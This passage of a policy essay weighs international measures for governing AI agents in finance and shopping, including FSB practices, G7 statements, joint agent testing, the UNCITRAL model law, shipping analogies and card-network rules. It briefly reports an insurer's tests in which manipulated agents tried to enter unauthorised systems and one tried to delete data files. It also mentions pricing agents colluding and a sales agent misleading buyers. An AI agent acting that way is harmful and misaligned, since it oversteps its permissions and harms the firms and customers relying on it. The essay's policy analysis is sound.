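The most detailed international text on agents in finance is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The text lists 12 practices, on which the FSB consulted in June 2026. Four concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, and the other eight concern particular uses, from choosing a model to managing outside suppliers.

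In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board warned that several agents may interact in unforeseen ways even without colluding, and that firms relying on the same models or data may act alike and worsen a crisis. But the draft's 12 practices cover how each firm manages its own AI, so a bank could follow all of them without learning whether its trading agent would sell at the same time as its rivals' agents.

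The FSB published the final version on October 15. In one of its cases, described in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

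The practices remain voluntary, but Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* predicts that national supervisors may come to use them to judge whether a firm meets its existing duties. A bank that ignored them could then find it harder to show that it had been careful.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has done less. In a June 17 statement that Breeden quotes, its leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI. The passage sets no deadline and does not mention agents. An essay in G7 France: The Évian Summit, a publication for the same meeting, had proposed shared protocols for agents, compatible safety standards and clear lines of accountability.

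National AI institutes have begun to test agents jointly. In a 2025 exercise, institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan and the UK examined fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. They mainly wanted to learn how to make such tests comparable. They gave agents set tasks instead of placing rival companies' agents in one market. The G7's digital ministers planned talks with the institutes' network in 2026 about making countries' methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. This work comes closest to what Boulanin and colleagues want, but it doesn't cover the interactions between rival companies' agents that worry them most.

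A common text for contracts already exists. In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the model law on automated contracting that Reed and colleagues discuss. If Germany and Britain both enacted it, courts in Munich and Manchester could apply the same test to an agent's mistaken order for 400 cameras. The model law would settle who is bound by the order, but it would not help anyone notice that thousands of agents were making the same mistake.

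The Partnership on AI points out in Just Security that existing international law also applies. States may not use agents to coerce other states, and arguably must take care that agents in their territory do not harm people elsewhere. But state responsibility usually covers only foreseeable harm, so an agent's unpredictability weakens a claim against a state, much as it weakens one against a company in national courts.

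| International measure | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | How financial firms manage their own AI | Nobody directly, though supervisors may use them |
| G7 leaders' statement | Talks on AI's opportunities and risks | Governments, politically but not legally |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | Methods for testing agents | Nobody |
| UNCITRAL model law | Contracts that software forms | Nobody until a country enacts it |
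| Existing international law | What states do with agents, and arguably what they allow | States, with no central enforcement |

None of these measures directly requires a company to do anything with its agents. Companies' legal duties still come from national or EU law and from contracts.

### What banks and ships can teach

Financial cooperation shows that international rules can affect what countries do without being binding. Bank supervisors agree on minimum standards for capital, the money a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors do, and each country then writes them into its own law. Because supervisors license banks, they can enforce the rules. They also have decades of practice working together, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) was created in response to the global financial crisis.

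An AI company, by contrast, generally needs no licence to release a shopping agent, and anyone with the skills can build one on a freely available model. Capital is also easier to measure than correlated behaviour, which may stay hidden until a rare event.

Even in finance, countries can take years to carry out an international agreement. In 2020 the G20 countries adopted a roadmap for making cross-border payments cheaper and faster. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026), meaningful progress still depends on action by national authorities and private companies. A common form for reporting incidents with AI agents could be delayed in the same way if each country first had to change its own reporting rules.

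Shipping offers a closer comparison for agents that meet without knowing each other. Under an international convention of 1972, two powered ships that meet head-on must each turn right (to starboard) so that they pass safely. Turning left would work just as well if everyone did it. A shared rule like this solves the problem on which the two models trained on American and Indian driving customs failed.

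Shipping also provides an example of identification and enforcement across borders. Large merchant ships carry permanent identification numbers, and ports can inspect foreign ships and detain any that are unsafe. For shopping agents, payment networks and large online stores could play the role of ports by turning away any agent without a valid credential.

The comparison with ships fails when the parties gain by breaking the rule. Neither captain wants a collision, so both have good reason to follow the rule. But two shops both profit when their pricing agents keep prices high, so someone would need to enforce a norm against collusion. Shipowners can also register their vessels in countries with lax enforcement, and an agent's maker could move to such a country even more easily. A ship must eventually enter a port, where it can be inspected, but an agent can avoid shops with strict rules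 and pay in stablecoins.

### Too little trade, and standards too early

Sceptics have good reason to ask why governments should negotiate over such a small market. In June, Breeden herself said that people still used agents mainly for recommendations. A treaty drafted now would govern products that may not exist in three years, and it would take up the time of officials who could be dealing with cyberattacks, which she considers the more immediate danger.

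Joint tests and a shared reporting form are much easier to arrange than a treaty, and they would produce the evidence needed to decide whether a treaty is worthwhile. Governments could also agree in advance on what would trigger talks on binding rules, such as agents' share of card payments reaching 1% in several countries, or the amount agents could withdraw from a large bank in an hour approaching the bank's available cash. Breeden argues that countries should build cooperation before a crisis, but the founding of the FSB in 2009, after the global financial crisis, suggests that they often wait for one.

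Early standards can also lock in bad ideas. The June draft of the FSB's practices suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). By October the FSB had dropped this advice and instead told firms that agents do not reason like humans. If the draft had been binding, banks might have spent those four months building personnel systems for agents.

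This is a good argument against setting fixed rules for how companies design or supervise agents while the technology is changing so quickly. It is a weaker argument against common reporting forms and common identities for agents. Countries can add a field to a reporting form without any change to the agents, and they can agree on who is responsible for an agent without agreeing on how it works. They would still need to choose the identity format carefully, because shops and banks would build systems around the first one.

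### Rules written by large companies

Large companies have the staff to take part in international consultations, and they often want rules that suit them. JPMorgan Chase told the FSB to focus on what firms need for oversight instead of treating agents like employees, and the final text no longer treats agents that way. This does not prove undue influence, since the criticism was sound and others may have made it too. But few of the shoppers and small firms that agents affect are likely to answer a consultation on bank governance.

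Financial firms also have mixed wishes. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) asked the FSB to encourage more consistent rules across countries, which would save global banks money. The GFMA (2026), an association of large financial firms, did not want the practices to become prescriptive rules. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the practices could not be enforced. The final version stayed voluntary, which was closer to what the industry wanted.

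International rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose an agent's maker has to pay €2 million for a security assessment before it can obtain credentials. That is two cents per user for a company with 100 million users, but €20 per user for a start-up with 100,000, which could be more than the start-up earns from each of them. Charging according to company size would reduce this problem, as would lighter checks for agents that can spend only small sums.

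Large companies would still have influence if the rules were left to the market. Google, OpenAI and the payment companies are already developing protocols that shops must support to get business from AI agents. Public bodies could at least require these companies to publish the rules and hear objections from smaller rivals.

### Rivalry between states

Governments that compete over AI may not want to test it together. At the June summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). When governments bargain over access, they may hesitate to let foreign testers examine their companies' best systems. China, where many leading open models come from, is not a member of the G7.

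Commercial agents are less sensitive than the most powerful unreleased models because they are already on sale, and testers can observe how a shopping agent bids and pays without seeing the model inside it. Rivals have also cooperated when they shared an interest in avoiding accidents, as when American and Soviet ships followed common collision rules during the Cold War. The Financial Stability Board would be a better place than the G7 to discuss agents in finance, since its members include both the US and China.

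The United States and China are unlikely to accept a kill switch that lets either country stop agents run by the other's companies. They could still agree to warn each other about faulty agents, with each government deciding for itself whether to switch them off. But a government that suspected an attack might keep the information secret.

### Card networks as global regulators

Private companies already run a system much like the one that advocates of international rules want. Unlike FSB practices and G7 statements, Visa's and Mastercard's rules are contractually binding on every bank that issues their cards, wherever it is based. If a network required every agent to present a credential, shops and banks in many countries would have to comply or risk losing access to its cards.

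For ordinary shopping, this is a serious argument against building new international institutions. The networks know how to settle disputes between a customer in one country and a shop in another, and they can change their rules faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. Public authorities might only need to check that the rules protect customers and don't unfairly exclude competitors.

Card networks have little control over most of the other dangers. They do not set shops' prices, run stock exchanges or stop savers from moving deposits between banks. They also earn money when agents buy, so they have more reason to make purchases run smoothly than to slow them. In the camera case, a card network could perhaps reverse the payment, but its ordinary payment data would not show which other buyers the sales agent had misled.
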